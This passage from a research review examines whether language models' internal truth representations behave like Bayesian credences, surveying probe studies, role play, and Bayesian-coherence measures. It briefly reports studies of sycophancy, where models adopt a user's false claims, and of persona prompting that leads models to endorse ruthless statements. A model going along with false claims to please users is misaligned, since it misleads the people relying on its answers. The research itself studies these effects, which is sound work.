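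The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as the table shows.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
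| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The contrast between general and topic-specific questions is the most useful part of the result. If the conversation had only rotated the direction that encodes truth, as Adarsh and colleagues found that documents do, the readings should have become less accurate for all statements. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly for how well it classified general facts after these same conversations, which accounts for some of the stability on general questions. But they report that the results hold across most of the later layers, so the choice of layer can't explain much.

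The researchers score the denial of conscious experience as the factual answer to the consciousness questions. This is debatable, since a model could reasonably be unsure about it. They included the chakras conversation partly because its questions have clearer answers, and the reversal there was at least as strong.

The readings changed in a similar way when Lampinen and colleagues asked Gemma the same questions about consciousness and let it write its own replies, so the effect doesn't depend on whether the model wrote the conversation. Model size seems to matter more. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, keeping the 70 of 100 runs that could classify general facts without a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse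 than chance even on general facts, so the method is a poor choice for tracking readings over long conversations.

### Role play and testimony

Lampinen and colleagues' preferred explanation for the reversals is that the model takes on the role the conversation gives it and its hidden states reorganise to fit that role, without any deeper change in what the model believes. Another possible explanation is that the model treats the claims in the conversation as testimony and its confidence shifts in response, as a credence would.

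The chakras result favours role play as an explanation because the shift is so large. The conversation contains almost no evidence that chakras have spiritual power, only the word of a chatbot that also claims to be a god, which should count heavily against it as a source. That might move a credence a little, but it shouldn't reverse it. The opposite day result also favours role play for the original direction, because an instruction to give wrong answers is not evidence about the world.

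Lampinen and colleagues rely most on a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. This supports role play less than it seems to, because a perfectly Bayesian reader could swing too. If the log odds that the model is conscious start at −2, and each argument for consciousness adds 3 while each argument against it subtracts 3, the reader would alternate between 1 and −2. Repeated arguments should gradually lose their effect, though, so swings that stayed as large throughout would favour role play. The cleanest test would use one transcript and change only which speaker the model plays. A credence should be the same for both speakers, since the evidence is the same.

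Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. In the story prompts, the user asks for a story, the model writes one, and the questions follow. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the name of the model under test changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did.

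Both explanations predict this, because a model that writes a story is not playing one of its characters, and a story is not testimony about the real world. The result does count against the hypothesis that the probe measures truth according to the text, since claims are stated as plainly in a story as in any conversation. The stories and conversations also differ in other ways, and most models will have a much firmer view about life inside the sun than about their own consciousness.

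At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals that the model is being evaluated and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the topic-specific margin a good part of the way back, though it stayed negative. The retraction is evidence, but it also casts the model in a new role as critic, so either could explain the shift. The margin for general facts also shrank, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that criticising itself makes the model less confident in its later answers. A source that admits repeated errors deserves less trust on other subjects, so the smaller general margin may be the most credence-like response in the study, although it comes from a single conversation.

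Role play on its own appears to have little effect on a truth probe's output. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, including Darwin and various generic figures from past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They then applied a truth probe they had trained on plain statements.

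The model took on the characters completely, giving the right name, birthplace and era every time. For all 15 characters, the probe gave higher scores to falsehoods the character would have believed than to ones he would have rejected. But the difference was small, and the believed falsehoods still scored close to the other falsehoods and well below the truths. Even after Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on 300 answers in character, the scores for believed falsehoods rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

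Unlike the chakras conversation, a persona prompt mostly doesn't assert the statements that the researchers then test. It describes who the character is, how he talks and what he could have known, whereas the replayed conversations are full of claims about the topic in question. If role play alone reorganised the hidden states, the Darwin prompt should also have produced a large shift. So the claims themselves seem to matter, as the testimony explanation predicts. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different models and probes. Sturgeon and colleagues also put each statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues put the answer in the model's turn, but Sturgeon's team got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

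Sturgeon and colleagues also found a link between probe score and resistance to pushback, which Tran did not. They had the model assert a falsehood in character, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by its claim about 7% of the time when the statement's probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation is weak (0.21) but positive, as expected if the score reflects something the model relies on.

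The most direct evidence that testimony affects a model's probed confidence would be a probe that responds to another speaker's assertion. Tran describes one such result, from Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger's *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions* (2026). In a task on which two language models collaborate, one model's assertion can shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. A credence should shift this way when a partner with relevant information speaks. The same shift would also appear if the representation tracked only what the two partners had agreed to take for granted, so the decisive test is whether the shift depends on how reliable the partner is.

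Models' answers depend on how reliable the source of a claim appears. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. The models also went along with claims from other sources, and far more often with experts and reference works than with the user. When the prompt gave the share of earlier questions that a source had got right, the models followed the source more often as that share rose. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

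Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. If the models had only been humouring the user, they should have returned to the right answer when only the grader would see it. The models did give slightly more weight to an unsupported claim from the user than to the same claim from a neutral third party, which is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

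Shapira and colleagues then found a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models, and set those weights to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Giving in to a user and learning from a document therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights.

None of these experiments uses a truth probe, and Tran's P(True) results give reason not to assume that a changed answer means a changed credence. A version with a probe would need to separate unsupported pressure from real information. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) has a suitable design. It presents each question alone, with a user who insists on a wrong answer, with a passage that supports a different answer, and with both. When both are present, the model's original answer, the user's answer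 and the passage's answer all differ. A frozen probe could be applied to all three answers in every condition. Its readings should barely change when only the user insists, and should move clearly towards the passage's answer when there is a passage. The reading for the user's answer would show how much of the change comes from pressure alone.

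## Comparisons with a known Bayesian answer

A user's insistence or an encyclopedia passage has no agreed likelihood ratio, so the experiments so far could mostly test only the direction of a shift. To judge its size, researchers need a correct answer to compare it with. They can calculate one from probabilities the model itself gives, or generate the evidence from a process whose probabilities they know.

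### Updates calculated from the model's own probabilities

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's output probabilities instead of a probe. In one item, the text mentions a conversation about literary styles and continues "My favourite author is". The probabilities the model then gives to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" are the priors. For the posteriors, the researchers insert the remark "I prefer reading social observers" before the author is named. For the likelihoods, they name one of the authors first and record the probability of the remark. They use a separate instance of the model each time, so no answer can influence another.

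If x is the remark and c₁ and c₂ are the authors, then

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)],

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

Bayes' rule makes the two equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them across all the items.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns Austen a probability of 0.01 and Shakespeare 0.04, and that it assigns the remark four times as much probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The log odds of Austen over Shakespeare should then rise by log 4, or about 1.39, which would make the two equally probable. If the remark instead changes the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.04, the log odds rise by log 2, or about 0.69, which is in the right direction but only half the expected update.

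Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model, in ten categories. The models were trained only to predict text, with no instruction tuning. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope is from a line fitted to the observed updates against the expected ones, and would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
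|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

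Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of model size. But the BCC ignores scale, so a model that always updated half as much as it should would get a perfect score. Imran and colleagues still preferred it to a measure of average error, because a model that gave every token the same probability would have no error. Its expected and observed updates would both be zero.

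Every slope was below 0.5, which looks like strong under-reaction to the evidence. Imran and colleagues leave the cause open, but report that the slope was lower when the model assigned the evidence a lower probability. I suspect noise is part of the explanation. The expected update sums differences over every token of the evidence, and tokens that have little to do with the author can add random error to that sum. Random error in the expected updates flattens the fitted line. If its variance equaled that of the true expected updates, the slope would be 0.5 even for a model that updated perfectly.

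The test also assumes that the order of the sentences doesn't matter. Someone who has just named Austen may describe their taste differently from someone who starts with their taste, so even a perfect model of text could get a BCC below 1. And a high BCC doesn't mean the likelihoods are sensible, since a model could be perfectly coherent while treating an interest in social observers as a sign of a Shakespeare fan.

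Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may be a poor proxy for credences. Their results are still a useful baseline for probes. If a probe measures a credence more directly than token probabilities do, its updates should follow Bayes' rule at least as closely as theirs.

### Probes on games with stated probabilities

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu made this comparison by calculating the BCC from probe readings. In one of their games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The prompt says the opponent is one of two types. In one example, type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 plays A with probability 0.63.

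Each move is therefore evidence of known strength. The likelihood ratio for type 1 over the other type is 0.28/0.63 ≈ 0.44 for an A and 0.72/0.37 ≈ 1.95 for a B. From even odds, a B should raise the probability of type 1 to 0.66, and an A in the next round should lower it to 0.46.

The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses its own move. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was close to 1 in the early rounds, so the reading moved by about the right amount. The slope fell below 1 in later rounds, and by round 10 the BCC was less than half its initial value. Updates also shrank in Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models' stated beliefs were less coherent than the probe readings at first, and they also became less coherent over time.

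Noise in the expected updates can't explain this decline, because the prompt fixes the likelihood ratios exactly. The scale of the probe's weights can't explain it either if the same probe reads every round, because rescaling the weights would change every slope by the same factor. A limit on how extreme the readings can get could still explain it. After many rounds the correct posterior is often close to 0 or 1, and a reading already near its limit has little room to become more extreme. Comparing readings near 0.5 with extreme ones from the same round would show whether this is the cause.

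The failure may also lie in how the model combines moves. At round 15, probes could recover the opponent's first and last moves from Llama's hidden states most easily and the middle moves least easily. A Bayesian would give every A the same weight, whenever it was played. The latest move is among the easiest to recover, so missing that move is probably not why the model under-reacts.

In another version of the game, the strength of the evidence depends on the colour of the round. In the example prompt, type 1 plays A with probability 0.82 in red rounds and 0.5 in blue ones, while type 2 plays it with probability 0.05 in red rounds and 0.8 in blue ones. An A in a red round therefore has a likelihood ratio of 16.4 in favour of type 1, but in a blue round the ratio is about 0.63, which favours type 2. The probes identified the type less than 65% of the time in this version, whereas those for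 the larger models had exceeded 75% in the simpler game. Sobotka and colleagues don't report separate slopes for strong and weak evidence, which would have been a more direct test.

One worry is that the probe, rather than the model, might do the inference. With n_A moves of A and n_B moves of B, the posterior log odds from an even start are

n_A log(0.28/0.63) + n_B log(0.72/0.37).

A linear probe could calculate this from the two counts only if the strategies were the same in every game. They differ, so the probe would have to multiply the counts by quantities that also vary, which a linear probe can't do. Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, and it predicted the opponent's type at close to chance. The model's hidden states must therefore already contain much of the inference.

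These probes were trained on data from the same games, so they are not frozen in the sense that matters for documents. They were trained to predict the opponent's actual type, whether or not the model used that information. Sobotka and colleagues say that what they call "internal beliefs" need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense. They found some evidence in a related game that the model does use the information the probes decode. Pushing the hidden states along a probe's direction for an opponent's strategy brought the model's play closer to how it would have played against that strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. But in about 95% of games, the models could have earned more by playing the best response to the decoded belief, so much of what the probe reads evidently doesn't affect the models' choices.

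### Posteriors in small transformers

Nobody knows exactly what training should have taught a large model. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between states an observer can't see and emit a visible token at each step.

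One of them, called Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its new state's token with probability 0.85 or each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075. The table follows an ideal observer who sees an A and then a B.

| Stage | State 1 (mostly A) | State 2 (mostly B) | State 3 (mostly C) |
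|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After seeing A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After allowing for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| After seeing B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

To get the last row, the observer multiplies the row above by the probability of a B in each state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Shai and colleagues write the whole step as

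η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is the row of probabilities before token x and η′ the row after it. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of going from one particular state to another and emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the numerator. If one plots these posteriors as points in a triangle, with a corner for certainty about each state, they form a fractal pattern.

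The transformer had four layers and hidden states of 64 numbers, and learned only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct posterior after each sequence, then fitted a linear regression that predicted it from the final layer's hidden state. The fractal appeared in the predictions, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, so they were typically off by about 0.02. The error was similar when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the sequences, the regression put every sequence near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

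In Mess3, the posterior over states is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so results on it can't show that the model represents anything beyond its next prediction. A second process emits two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities, so it can be used to distinguish a representation of the belief state from one of the next prediction.

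Here Shai and colleagues used regression to recover belief states from the transformer's activations, then measured the distances between them. These distances closely matched those between the true posteriors (R² = 0.95) and poorly matched those between the next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore encoded distinctions that would matter only for later tokens. But the regression worked only on all the layers together, so a confidence probe that reads one layer could miss a posterior encoded across several.

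### Why the result may not carry over

The processes had three to five states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that for natural language, a full posterior would need more dimensions than a hidden state has, so a model would have to compress it. They also didn't test how the transformer computes its updates. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) argue that attention heads carry out a partial form of Bayesian updating, adapted to processing many tokens in parallel.

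The more serious problem for credences is that the posterior is about the process producing the text, rather than the world the text describes. Training to predict text rewards a model for inferring that process, including the writer's purposes and mistakes. If a novel makes Sydney the capital of Australia, an ideal predictor should expect the next chapter to do the same. Its posterior over the process behind the text has changed a great deal, while a credence about the real Australia should hardly have moved. This difference doesn't arise in Mess3, where there is nothing for the tokens to describe beyond the process that generates them.

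The regression was also trained to predict the correct posterior, while a truth probe or correctness probe is trained on other labels. The regression's success shows that the information is linearly readable, but a probe trained on plain statements might still read a different direction.

Later work has used more ordinary models and texts. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompted off-the-shelf language models with long sequences from hidden Markov models. Linear probes fitted on 1,000 tokens recovered the correct posteriors on the other 4,000 better than they recovered shuffled or random ones. The models had not been trained on the process, so they must have inferred it from the prompt. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that in Shai's experiments the process dictates the whole language. It reports that a model also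 tracks the posterior over a hidden variable planted in natural-looking text.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies a model fine-tuned on the choices of an ideal Bayesian assistant. In each of several rounds, the assistant picks one of three flights and receives feedback. A probe on the difference between the model's hidden states after two successive rounds of feedback predicted the size of the assistant's update with a correlation of 0.59. This measures the response to evidence more directly than any probe of a single hidden state. However, the model had learned from examples of Bayesian behaviour, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

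### Examples and steering as additive changes

Bayes' rule also predicts that independent pieces of evidence of equal strength should each add the same amount to the log odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested a modified version of this prediction on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They asked the model whether it would say things such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", after up to 128 examples of a persona answering similar questions. The personas included a psychopath and a moral nihilist. In some runs the researchers also steered the model at one layer, using the difference between its average hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts. They modelled the result as

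log odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The other four numbers come from fitting the formula to the data. The constant b stands for the log odds at the start, a and γ scale the effects of steering and examples, and α controls how quickly further examples lose their force.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, since 16^0.5 = 4. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the examples only need to add the other 2, which takes 4 examples. Small changes near such a crossover can therefore produce large changes in behaviour.

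For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated with the real ones at 0.98 on average across five personas, and the predicted crossovers with the real ones at 0.97. A general push towards "Yes" can't explain the effect of steering, because the persona's answer to half of the questions was "No".

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior and examples as evidence, because steering has the same effect whatever the prompt contains. The formula can't confirm this interpretation, since priors and evidence both add to the log odds.

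Later examples count for less than earlier ones, which departs from the simple Bayesian prediction but may be reasonable. With α at 0.5, four examples count only twice as much as one. That would be a mistake if the examples were independent, but they all come from one conversation, and related evidence should count for less. Because the researchers estimated α from the model's behaviour, the fit doesn't show whether the discount is justified. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar discount to model how language models learn the structure of a graph from a prompt, and adds a penalty for complex hypotheses to the prior.

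Even as a description of behaviour, the formula fits averages better than single responses and covers only choices between two options. It fails under strong steering, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A model that agrees with a ruthless statement after dozens of ruthless examples has learned which role to play, much as the models in the opposite-day conversations did, so the "belief" in the formula is not a credence about the world.

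Still, if a frozen probe's log odds are a straight-line function of the model's, additivity predicts that a document should shift the probe's log odds by the same amount whether or not steering has already changed their starting value. Schouten and colleagues' intervention on premises used only one steering strength, so it couldn't test this.

### Strength, number and independence of documents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have read a frozen probe while varying the strength, number or independence of documents. Sobotka and colleagues come closest, with games in which the evidence varies in strength and accumulates over rounds. But an opponent's moves in these games are independent by design and don't compete with anything the model learned in training.

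Work on model outputs offers ways to analyse such an experiment. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) considers evidence that proposes an answer v, and compares v with a rival y:

final log odds = (1 + a) × prior log odds + evidence term.

For a Bayesian, a is 0 and the evidence term is the log likelihood ratio. A negative a means the evidence also weakens the model's prior preferences. Fitting the same equation to a frozen probe's readings for statements with different priors would separate the effect of evidence from that of a rotated truth vector.

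The Bayesian evidence term depends on the number of possible wrong answers as well as the reliability of the source. A report from a source that is right with probability 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9, as in the earlier examples, only if there is one possible wrong answer. If there are ten, and a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of them, it names v when y is true with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The ratio is then 0.9/0.01 = 90. A report about which of many cities is a capital can therefore justify a much larger shift than a yes-or-no report from the same source.

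A single probe reading may also fail to show how much evidence lies behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes the content of a belief from its evidence weight. Suppose two observers of a coin start by treating every possible rate of heads as equally likely. One then sees 5 heads in 10 tosses and the other sees 50 in 100, so both give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. After 10 more heads in a row, the first should give 0.73 and the second 0.54. A probe reading of 0.5 would be right in both cases before the new tosses, and only the change in the reading after them could show whether the model had kept track of the amount of evidence.

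A simple test for documents could compare two independent reports of equal strength with one report and an exact copy of it. The independent pair should move a probe's log odds twice as far as a single report, while the copied pair should move them no further than a single report. If the model discounted all repeated evidence as in Bigelow's formula with α at 0.5, both pairs would move the log odds about 1.4 times as far as one report. Because these predictions are ratios, researchers could test a frozen probe against them even if its readings were badly calibrated.
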